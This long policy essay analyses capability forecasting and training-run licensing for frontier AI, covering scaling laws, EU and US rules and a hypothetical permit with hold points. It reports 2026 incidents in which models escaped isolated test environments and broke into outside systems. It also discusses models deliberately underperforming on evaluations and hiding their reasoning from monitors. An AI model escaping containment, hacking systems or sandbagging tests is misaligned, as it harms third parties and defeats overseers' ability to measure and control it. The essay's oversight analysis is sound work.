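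This is good evidence that the second half of a run can be forecast from the first, but weaker evidence that a run can be forecast before it starts. Changing the numerical precision of one layer raised the ceiling in an early version of the method from 0.52 to 0.61. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, and in some runs scores on other benchmarks stalled while scores on the original kind of problem kept rising.

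Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested forecasts on a wider range of tasks. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters, once on math alone and once on math and coding, and fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of each run. One was the law above, which levels off, while the other rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. Both fitted almost perfectly. The researchers then continued the runs to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The math-only run stayed closer to the curve that keeps rising, but the run with coding leveled off. The close fit to early results had therefore not shown which curve would forecast better. Forecasts held up well on math but were less reliable on coding and planning.

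The same math training also changed two base models' performance in opposite directions on many tasks outside math, so a developer cannot assume that an ability it doesn't train will stay the same.

A forecast must also specify how many attempts the model gets. On one planning task, training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. On several math tests, training raised the single-attempt rate but lowered the share of problems solved at least once. An attacker who can keep trying unnoticed needs to succeed only once, so a forecast of average performance may not be the relevant one.

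Longer-range forecasts have worked in simpler settings. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate predictions for training runs up to 100 times larger in two computer games. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that pre-training loss predicted performance after reinforcement learning better than performance before it. If that holds at the frontier, the later stages might add less uncertainty than they seem to.

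No comparable scaling law exists for tools and prompts. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the level that the best post-trained models reach for a given amount of pre-training compute. This is more useful to a regulator than an average, because a determined user will look for the best method. But the estimate can include only methods that people have already tried, so one made before reasoning models appeared would have been too low.

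### How expert forecasts have turned out

A regulator could also ask outside experts. They usually forecast the best score any model will reach by a certain date, so their forecasts depend on future spending and new methods as well as on scaling.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 169 people between June and October 2022. Some were experts in fields such as AI, and others were "superforecasters", people with a strong record on earlier questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress.

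The institute's later expert panel also seems to have underestimated AI progress. Its median expert predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute concluded from newer results that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. The panel's members also differ widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

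Forecasters do not always guess too low. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in its survey for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, though too low on AI companies' revenue, but that survey looked only a year ahead. An expert panel might help a regulator estimate when a dangerous ability will appear somewhere in the industry, but it can't show whether a particular training run will produce one.

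### OpenAI's Astra determination

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Such a model needs stronger safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never releases it.

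On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the threshold. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it concluded that Astra had. By then it had more evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent ones. While taking it, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system.

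OpenAI based its August statement on expert assessments and several days of tests on a model that already existed, so it was not a forecast made before training. Neither post gives such a forecast for Astra. The statement is also poor evidence of forecasting accuracy, because "cannot rule out" would have been just as true if later tests had cleared the model. A statement that Astra had a 70% chance of meeting the threshold could have been scored for accuracy, at least as part of a longer record.

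It was still a useful basis for action. Without waiting for a final determination, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. But the pause shows that some work on the model had been going on without those protections. Outsiders cannot tell from the two posts how long Astra had the ability before the tests revealed it.

OpenAI had held back a large reinforcement learning run for later versions of Astra, and restarted it on August 28 after introducing stricter safety and security requirements. It published no forecast of what the run would produce.

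| Forecast or finding | When it was made | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss | Just after training began, without results from the run | Accurate |
| GPT-4's coding scores | Before training ended, from earlier information | Mostly accurate, with the hardest problems left out |
| Math scores after reinforcement learning | From the first half of the run | Accurate on similar problems |
| Hard programming score in 2026, by the expert panel | Before the models that beat expectations had been tested | Too low |
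| Astra "cannot rule out" Critical | After tests on an existing model | OpenAI designated it Critical 25 days later |

### What kind of forecast is good enough

How accurate a forecast must be depends on what the regulator will use it for. A rough estimate that errs high is enough to decide which runs to examine and how well the developer must protect the weights. If the estimate proves too high, the developer will have spent too much on security, but it can still train the model. Regulators can probably already make such an estimate from compute and the results of earlier models.

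A loss forecast can also help officials monitor a run. If the loss departs from the forecast, the training differs in some way from what the developer described, and officials have a reason to ask why. But a normal loss doesn't show that the model is safe, so they would still need to test its capabilities at checkpoints. Forecasts from one checkpoint to the next are better supported than forecasts of a whole run, at least for tasks similar to those in training and up to about twice the compute.

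The hardest decision is whether to approve an entire training run on a forecast that the finished model will stay below a capability threshold. The developer has to estimate an upper limit on how capable the model could become at a dangerous task, including after any later improvements. Current evidence supports such an estimate only when the threshold is far away, for instance when models from similar earlier runs failed even the easier parts of the task. Near the threshold, a forecast can justify precautions and earlier tests, but it can't establish that the model will be safe. It is equally poor evidence that the model will be dangerous, so a regulator that refused every doubtful run would block many whose models would have stayed below the threshold.

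### The record of past errors a regulator would need

Developers could make their forecasts more useful by recording them and comparing them with the results. Before each large training run, a developer would register a predicted range or probability, along with the compute used to train the small models it was based on. The developer would also name the exact test and specify the tools, prompts and number of attempts allowed, because a prediction of "significant cyber capability" would be as hard to check as most forecasts in environmental impact statements.

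The record must include the failures, the abandoned runs and the abilities that the developer could not forecast. It should count false alarms as well as missed dangers, as the drug companies' study of animal tests did. Someone other than the developer should measure the results and retest the model after post-training and when users find better ways to prompt it. Without these retests, a forecast could look accurate only because the first test missed part of what the model could do.

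Changes in the tests can also distort the record. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared two versions of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 50% reliability. Across seven models, a doubling on the old version corresponded to growth by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. A forecast that was right on the old version would therefore look too low if checked against the new one. The regulator needs to keep the old test, or run both versions on enough models to convert between them.

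Even a perfect record would take a long time to become convincing. Suppose a developer names a score before each run that it is 95% sure the model will not exceed. If ten models in a row stay below their limits, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, because a method that fails that often has about a 5% chance of ten straight successes. After 30 successes, the rate could still be almost 10%. Few companies do that many frontier runs, so a regulator would have to combine records from several developers and include smaller models. These calculations also assume that the runs are independent, but a new training method could make many forecasts wrong at once. Reasoning models, for example, might have invalidated any forecast based on pre-training alone.

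## AI rules and proposals that apply before or during training

Neither the European Union nor the United States makes a developer wait for approval before it trains a frontier model. The EU requires developers to notify it of large models, and its voluntary code calls for developers to forecast when their models will reach more dangerous levels of ability. In 2026 the US government influenced when two companies could offer new models to the public, although no licensing statute gives it that power. A bill in Congress would require permission before development.

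| Measure | What it asks of the developer | Status, December 2026 | Who judges the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice within two weeks of reaching a compute threshold, or of knowing that the model will reach it | In force | European Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | Forecasts of higher risk tiers, and risk assessment during development | In effect, voluntary | The developer, with later review by the Commission |
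| US reporting rule of 2023 | Reports on training plans, security and test results | Revoked in January 2025 | Nobody, since the rule set no safety standard |
| US framework for frontier models | Unpublished | Officially voluntary | The administration |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A charter and a plan before development, then approval before release | In committee | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
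| S. 2938 | Participation in federal testing before release | In committee | Department of Energy |

### Notice under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is capable enough to pose "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, half the figure that Belfield gives for GPT-4. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their use of chips in advance, so the notice can be due before training begins. In guidelines issued in July 2025, the Commission said that developers should estimate the total compute before the main pre-training run begins.

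A developer that decides on March 1 to train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission by March 15, but it can start training on March 2. Similarly, the owner of an American power plant sends the state an emissions projection and begins work without waiting for an answer. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute. If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

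Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also tell a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act does not expressly empower it to stop a training run. The Act covers models that developers place on the EU market, so it may not cover one that a company trains and uses only internally, the situation that worried METR.

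### Forecasts under the Code of Practice

The EU published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. A company that does not sign must show in another way that it meets its legal duties.

Signatories divide each major risk into tiers, generally defined by what a model can do, and include at least one tier that none of their models has reached. They then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

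Such an estimate can be specific enough to check. For example, a company might say that it is 60% likely to have a model in the next cyber tier within nine months. The Commission could collect and score these forecasts, which would begin the record of past errors that a licensing authority would need. But the estimate concerns the company's whole series of models and does not have to predict what any particular run will produce. A company whose forecast proves wrong has to update its plans, but it does not automatically have to stop work.

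The Code's rule on accepting risk is stronger. A signatory may continue developing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable under criteria it set beforehand. The criteria must include a safety margin that allows for later improvements in the model, for tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and for how accurate similar assessments have been. The signatory also chooses points during development for lighter evaluations, such as after a certain amount of training compute.

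Unlike at a hold point, the company does not have to wait at these points for anyone else to accept the results. The company gives the Commission its general safety framework, and later a report on the model around the time of release. The Commission can dispute the company's judgment and use its powers under the Act. By then, however, the company may have finished training, and it would be too late for an outsider to stop the run over a decision made halfway through.

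### Reporting rules in the United States

The United States briefly required companies developing powerful AI models to report their training plans. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed the requirement under the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national defense. The general threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's. Companies had to report their training activities, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would also cover plans for the next six months.

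President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, before the department had adopted the proposal. Officials could have learned about a training run from the reports before it started, but the reports would not have given them the power to refuse it. The value of the reports would have depended on what officials did with the warning, such as helping to secure the weights or preparing tests.

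California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also send summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use to the state, normally every three months. The state can seek civil penalties, but developers do not need approval to train, use or release a model.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, may add a federal reporting duty. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was revising the bill that month. The new version would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement. These requirements could reveal changes in a company's development methods that its compute figures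 would not show.

### Does federal control of releases amount to licensing?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional cybersecurity abilities. President Trump responded with an executive order on June 2. The order said that the relevant section did not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and the public lost access to both.

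On June 26 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said officials had asked for the limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" and said the company had planned to open access that day. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. In early August the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for frontier models but did not publish it.

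*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market, so a request to delay a release carried an implied threat. The article also warns that a president could use secret criteria to favor friendly companies or demand changes to what a model says. It accepts, though, that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and it calls on Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and judicial review.

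The administration can reply that its framework is voluntary and that OpenAI agreed to the delay, and it is true that no law made OpenAI wait for approval. But Altman's comments are good evidence that the government's request changed the company's plans. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI agreed because it feared export controls, since it may also have hoped for government contracts or been concerned about the model itself.

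The order does not rule out mandatory licensing before release, although the Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes it that way. The clause provides only that one section of the order does not authorize licensing, and officials may still have other powers. The Commerce Department used one of them when it applied export controls.

This arrangement lacks features that make a license useful to a developer, such as the FDA's deadline for objecting to a new trial and its duty to explain a clinical hold in writing. It also has no published criteria, so a developer cannot know what evidence would satisfy the administration, and outsiders cannot judge whether a delay prevented harm or was a false alarm. The government's reported interventions concerned models that already existed, so they could not have prevented theft or misuse during training.

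### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would require

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it about three weeks later as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is ready to regulate it.

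Press accounts differ on what would happen after the pause. The Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, published in the Los Angeles Times, mentions only approval before deployment. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before development. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* likewise describes government authorization to develop or distribute such models.

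These accounts are compatible, because each describes a different part of the process. Combined, they give the following order:

1. The pause begins at once. While it lasts, nobody may train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, or deploy one that is still unreleased. The House bill generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and the head of the department would adjust the figure every year.
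2. The pause ends when the department is fully staffed and has issued the required safety rules.
3. A company obtains a charter before it develops or sells advanced AI.
4. It submits a plan before it develops a system.
5. It obtains approval before it deploys the finished system.

The charter would therefore be the permission to train, more like a license for the company than a construction permit for one reactor. None of these accounts describes separate approval of each training run. Roll Call describes companies submitting plans and getting approval for deployment, so whether the department could reject a plan may depend on its rules. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, also describes credentials for AI labs and reports that companies would have to give the department full access to their data centers and computer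 systems.

Licensing the company could avoid the NRC's mistake of hardly examining the utilities it allowed to build reactors. When deciding on a charter, officials could check before training whether a developer can secure its weights and contain its models. Those checks would provide less information about what a particular run will produce, which the plan would have to cover. The bill's sponsors leave the detailed safety rules to the department.

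The pause has no fixed end date in these accounts, so a slow department would prolong it. The ban on modification makes sense as a way to cover post-training, but taken literally, it could also stop a developer from retraining a released model to correct a dangerous flaw.

### Forecasting whether a model would be superintelligent

Sanders and Casar's proposed ban on artificial superintelligence would be permanent, so a developer would have to predict whether a planned model could fall under it. The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence in September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their early summary, included systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The later version, reported in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, covers an AI that exceeds human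 performance across most domains. Both versions include systems capable of disempowering humanity.

The later definition probably bans fewer models but is still hard to apply. A regulator would have to decide which domains count and whether to compare the model with an average person or the best experts. It could settle those questions by writing tests. A developer planning a training run would then have to forecast results on tests of very advanced abilities, and such forecasts are least reliable near a threshold.

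The bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. According to Roll Call, Casar said the bill would ban systems with these characteristics, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. A developer would have to ensure that the finished model lacked any banned ability, whereas a warning sign might only lead to more tests. Deception is also a matter of degree, so the department would need to say how much is too much, and under what conditions.

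Individuals who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a serious risk. A developer that forecast carefully and was wrong would have a better defense than one whose own staff had predicted the danger. That is a fair way to assign blame, but it could discourage companies from asking their staff for frank forecasts. Barring prosecutors from using good-faith forecasts as evidence would reduce the problem, but it would also remove some evidence against companies that ignored their forecasts.

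If a model turned out to be dangerous, the department could order the company to disconnect it from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative, according to Tom's Guide. Companies could lose their authorization, and those involved in violations could forfeit assets. A board of experts would give the department scientific advice, as the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards does for the NRC.

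### The prospects of the bill and the narrower alternative

Both versions of the bill went to committee. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November's elections, according to Lau and colleagues. Representative Yassamin Ansari then called for the party to make a pause and a ban its first priority, but it is unclear whether more moderate Democrats will agree.

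President Trump opposes restricting superintelligence. Even if every Democrat backed the bill, the party would need four more senators to end debate under the Senate's current rules, or 11 more senators and about 31 more representatives to override a veto with all members voting. Casar argues that no other industry is regulated through voluntary promises based on companies' own risk tolerance. Opponents fear that a pause in one country would help its competitors, and some want an international agreement first. Brendan Steinhauser, whose group Alliance for Secure AI supports action on superintelligence, prefers "a more measured approach".

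S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would intervene later. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the starting threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. The Energy Department would set up a testing program within 90 days of enactment. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department requested, including code, training data and weights (LegisLetter's *S. 2938*).

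The bill would forbid a developer to deploy a system unless it had met these duties. According to the text on congress.wiki, violations would bring fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill would require developers to participate but not to pass, so a developer could cooperate fully, learn that its model was dangerous, and still satisfy the condition. The National Environmental Policy Act is similar in this respect. The tests would still give officials better evidence than a forecast, which they could use under other laws or to ask Congress for the power to refuse permission.

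The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee considered training controls and a power to stop in *Guardrails for growth* (November 18, 2026). Committee reports can make recommendations to the government but do not change the law.

### Safety cases and pauses inside companies

Developers can also impose conditions on their own training. One way is to write a safety case before a run, an idea OpenAI took up in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026). Writing one can force a company to set out its assumptions, but if the company also decides whether the case is good enough, nobody outside the company can refuse the run.

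Company policies written to satisfy the law focus on deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessment to externally deployed models and to some internal deployments, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. When it presented the framework in May, OpenAI (2026) said that its separate Preparedness Framework includes internal practices beyond what current law requires. OpenAI's stricter protections for models in development are therefore partly company policy, which it can revise.

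Accidents in the summer of 2026 showed why earlier controls matter. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, the OpenAI models that breached Hugging Face had broken out of an isolated test environment and also reached four other services. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got onto the internet from external evaluators' systems and broke into real organizations' systems. Meta said one of its models had hacked another company after a testing mistake gave the model internet access.

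All of these incidents happened during testing, so a rule that applied only to release would not have covered the activity that caused the harm. A better forecast of the models' abilities might have prompted more caution. But the Meta incident began with a set-up error, which a check of the network before the test could have caught without a forecast of the model's abilities. A regulator could make this check a hold point, with an outside inspector confirming that the test environment is isolated before a model receives tools for attacking computers.

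When Sanders announced his bill on September 3, his office quoted AI companies' pledges to halt development if it became unsafe, and said none of the companies had taken "meaningful steps" to act on them. That claim was too sweeping, because OpenAI had paused some of its work on Astra and delayed a large training run, giving up time while its competitors could continue.

OpenAI's case shows the limits of a voluntary pause. The company chose which work to stop, wrote the new security requirements and decided that it had met them. No American law required it to show anyone else the evidence before it restarted the run.

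## How a training permit for frontier AI could work

A training permit would be a license that a developer needs before starting a large training run. Researchers have published several outlines for one, and three are specific enough to compare.

### Three published designs

Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divides AI development into three stages, assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it, and describes how each could need its own license. Microsoft, for example, would need one for the data centers where OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI would need another to train a model there and a third to release it. Before training began, a regulator could require secure buildings and chips, limits on who can access the model, and a program for detecting disloyal staff. The developer would also have to test the model at regular intervals during training, though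 Smith does not ask for a forecast of the results.

Smith also mentions a lighter version, a single license at deployment that depends on how the developer trained the model. This would do little about theft during training, which is one of his reasons for regulating earlier.

Belfield would first require developers to give advance notice of large training runs, then add requirements as models become more capable. Developers would later have to submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, including evidence of the expected capabilities and risks, security details, and testing plans. Eventually the regulator might have to approve each frontier run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some biological experiments. Security standards would also tighten. RAND, a research organization, has defined five levels of protection for model weights. According to Belfield, no company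 met the third level as of September 2024, so none could be expected to stop a criminal gang or a malicious employee, let alone a hostile state.

Belfield also considers how to detect developers who skip the process. Auditors could receive anonymized reports on how the largest data centers use their chips. Under one proposal, auditors would send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a late response could mean that the chip was being used for an undeclared training run.

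The forecast matters most in the flowchart Avin published in *AI Regulation*. The company renting out the chips first checks the developer against a sanctions list. The model's expected capabilities then determine its legal status. A low-risk model faces no further requirements under the scheme, a high-risk one needs permission, and training a very high-risk one is a serious crime. A developer with permission assesses the risks, an auditor reviews the assessment, and the regulator receives it. The developer then trains a small version of the model, which an outside evaluator tests before the developer trains a larger one.

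This relies heavily on a prediction that developers make badly. Two runs could have almost the same forecast, yet one could be a licensed activity and the other a crime. A wrong forecast would matter less under Smith's design, because its security rules apply whatever the model turns out to do. But the design helps the regulator less in deciding which runs need the most attention.

### A hypothetical application

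Suppose a developer wants to train a model with ten times as much compute as its last one. The licensing authority worries that the model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The authority has a test of that ability, scored from 0 to 100, and treats 70 as the danger threshold. The scores, probabilities and costs in this example are illustrative.

The permit combines eight tools from older regimes. Some appear in published proposals for AI, and others are inferences from how those regimes work.

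| Tool | Form in the permit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary dossier | Expected capabilities, security and test plans, submitted before training | Belfield's proposal. The rule that security plans must be final is an inference |
| Safety margin | Stronger safeguards come first unless the forecast's upper bound is below 70 | The EU's voluntary code calls for a margin. The formula is an inference |
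| Default clock | Silence permits a pilot model after 30 days, but not the main run | Inference |
| Hold points | Outsiders test the model during training, and the run waits for the authority | Tests proposed by Smith and Avin. The wait is an inference |
| Stop rule | The run halts if a score is at least 8 points above its forecast | Stopping on unexpected risk is Avin's proposal. The number is an inference |
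| Acceptance criteria | Tests named before training, which the model must pass before release | Smith proposes a release test. Fixing it before training is an inference |
| Reopening | New evidence sends an approved model back for review | Monitoring after release is Smith's proposal. The power to reopen is an inference |
| Public record | The authority publishes each forecast and result | Inference |

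### The preliminary dossier

The developer first submits a dossier with the contents Belfield lists. The NRC can accept a similar preliminary report for a reactor because the plant is harmless until it has fuel, and a complete review takes place before the fuel is loaded.

AI training meets only part of that condition. The authority can review the finished model before release, but a thief can copy a partly trained model, and the model might break out of its test environment. The dossier's description of the model's capabilities can therefore be provisional, but its security and containment plans have to be final, and the authority has to inspect them before the run starts. The authority should also examine the company as closely as it examines the plans, which the NRC failed to do with the builders of Zimmer and Midland.

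The dossier could be a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends the format to companies and governments but says it needs more work before it can substantially inform decisions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats a full safety case as a goal, and concedes that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be hard because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

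Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms a decision the company has already made. They also object to writing a separate safety case for pre-training, since choices made at one stage affect the risks at another. A permit that required one document before training and an unrelated one before release would invite this problem, so the developer should keep a single dossier and revise it at each hold point.

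*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) goes further and envisages developers making the case for release before development starts. They could describe how they intend to earn approval, but they could not show that a model that doesn't exist yet is safe to release, so the authority should treat their case as a plan.

### The safety margin

Dividing a drug's first dose by ten works when a smaller dose has a weaker effect and the animals react to the drug as people do. Starting too low also does little harm, since researchers can raise the dose later in the trial.

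The margin for a capability score has to come from the size of past forecasting errors. Dividing the score makes no sense, because a model that scores 7 is not one-tenth as dangerous as a model that scores 70, and the developer can't choose the score the way a doctor chooses a dose. Few developers have published enough forecasts to measure these errors, so AI training does not yet meet this condition.

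Suppose this developer does have a forecasting record, and its past errors average zero, follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation of 8. It forecasts a score of 50 after post-training. The one-sided 95% upper bound, which the true score should exceed only one time in 20, is 50 + 1.645 × 8, or about 63. The danger threshold is 20 points, or 2.5 standard deviations, above the forecast, so the chance of crossing it is about 0.6%.

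| Standard deviation of past errors | 95% upper bound | Chance of reaching 70 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 63 | 0.6% |
| 15 | 75 | 9% |

If the authority requires the upper bound to be below 70, the developer passes in the first case and fails in the second, even though the forecast is the same. The developer would pass with any standard deviation up to about 12.

The 0.6% figure depends heavily on the developer's forecasting record. If past forecasts had been 5 points too low on average, the chance would be 3%. If the forecasts had no such bias but covered only six runs, it would be about 3.4%, because six runs are too few to measure the typical error well. A new training method could make the record irrelevant.

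Failing the margin test need not mean refusal. The authority could let the run go ahead once the developer had installed the security and containment that a model above the threshold requires. An economist's rule for when to demand this is:

safeguards come first if p × L > C

Here p is the chance of crossing the threshold, L is the average loss if the model crosses it without the safeguards, and C is the cost of the safeguards. The rule assumes the safeguards would prevent the whole loss.

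Suppose the safeguards cost $100 million. If the chance of crossing is 0.6%, they are worth installing first when the loss would be more than about $16 billion. If the chance is 9%, that figure falls to about $1.1 billion. The authority doesn't need an exact estimate of the loss if even the lowest credible estimate is above the relevant figure.

The rule fails when credible estimates lead to opposite decisions. Suppose the worst outcome would cost $1 trillion, and one crossing in 100 would lead to it. The average loss per crossing is then $10 billion, so a 0.6% chance of a crossing carries an expected loss of about $62 million, which is less than the safeguards cost. If one crossing in ten would lead to the disaster, the expected loss is $620 million, and the safeguards should come first. Nobody has a record of past crossings to show which estimate is closer, so the decision rests on a guess.

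For losses like these, a legislature would do better to set a limit on the chance of crossing, as the FAA does for expected casualties. The limit would still reflect a guess about the loss, but the guess would be in the law, where people could debate it.

### When silence counts as permission

The FDA's 30-day default is tolerable because drug trials start small and the agency can halt them at any time.

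A pilot model trained with one-hundredth of the planned compute meets that condition if earlier models of its size and type have proved harmless. The main run does not, because it may last for months and no order from the authority can bring back a stolen copy of the model. Under the hypothetical permit, the pilot could therefore go ahead if the authority had not responded within 30 days, but the main run would need explicit approval.

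OpenAI did something similar while its largest reinforcement learning run was on hold. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company used smaller runs to study how the models behaved and to check its safeguards.

An authority could also build the default into the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes hardware that would carry out very large training runs only with a cryptographic license, a digital code that the authority issues. The license could expire after a set time or cover a particular run. If the authority didn't renew an expiring license, the run would stop. That would protect the public from an inattentive authority, but a slow authority would hold up the developer's work. It would also work only on chips with this mechanism.

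### Hold points during training

Raising the dose in steps protects drug trial volunteers if harm shows up before the next step and each step is small enough that they would survive an unexpected reaction.

Training can meet the first condition, because a developer can save a checkpoint, pause the run and resume it later without damaging the model. Whether it meets the second depends on how far apart the tests are. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, quotes an early promise by the company to evaluate its models at every doubling of effective compute, which accounts for better training methods as well as more computing. Company policies typically call for tests during training and before and after deployment, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In the hypothetical permit, the authority sets four hold points, and outside evaluators run the test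 at each.

| Hold point | Forecast in the dossier | Score | What follows |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| A quarter of pre-training | 38 | 39 | The run continues |
| Half of pre-training | 41 | 52 | The stop rule applies |
| End of pre-training | 44, later revised to 65 | 64 | The run continues under stronger safeguards |
| After post-training | 50, later revised to 71 | 72 | The model is above the danger threshold |

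A hold point works well for catching an ability that grows steadily, or faster than the developer forecast. It also gives inspectors a reason to visit, and they may find that the test environment is wrongly connected to the internet. But a model could gain a dangerous ability between two hold points, especially if they are far apart.

Abilities added after the last test are a bigger gap. Letting a model compute for longer when it answers can raise its score without changing its weights, so there is no training step at which to place a hold point. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also notes that this kind of compute is becoming more important. Evaluators can reduce the problem by testing the model with good tools and far more time than ordinary users would give it, and the permit can treat a large increase in either as a new hold point.

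A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. If it recognized the halfway test and deliberately underperformed, evaluators might record a score of 52 when its true score was 65. Avin's list of threats that the flowchart does not address includes deceptive models that emerge without warning between scaling steps.

OpenAI examines the reasoning a model writes down as it works. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls a model more "monitorable" if its reasoning and actions reliably reveal its mistakes and misbehavior. For example, a model that writes that it intends to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. If monitorability falls from one hold point to the next, the authority has reason to trust the other scores less. A good monitorability result would still be weak evidence about a model that can hide its reasoning.

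Hold points don't prevent theft, and may make it slightly more likely, because the weights sit on the developer's servers while the evaluators work. A thief with enough chips could take a half-trained model and finish training it, so the authority must inspect the developer's security before the run begins.

### The stop rule

A stop rule works in a drug trial when doctors can observe the volunteers, the protocol precisely defines the result that triggers a stop, and stopping the drug ends the danger, which did not happen with fialuridine.

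AI training could meet the first two conditions better than most activities. The computers already record what happens in a run, and an outside monitor could receive each test score as soon as the developer does. NIH had no such access to the experiments in Wuhan. The last condition is harder to meet, because halting a run stops the model from improving but does not delete its weights.

In the hypothetical run, the developer must halt and report if a score is at least 8 points above the forecast for that hold point. Halfway through pre-training, the model scores 52 against a forecast of 41. The forecast on which the authority approved the run was wrong, although a score of 52 is not itself dangerous. The last doubling of compute added 13 points. If the next one does the same, the model will score 65 at the end of pre-training and 71 after post-training, which is expected to add 6 points.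 The authority therefore requires the safeguards for a model above the threshold before the run can resume.

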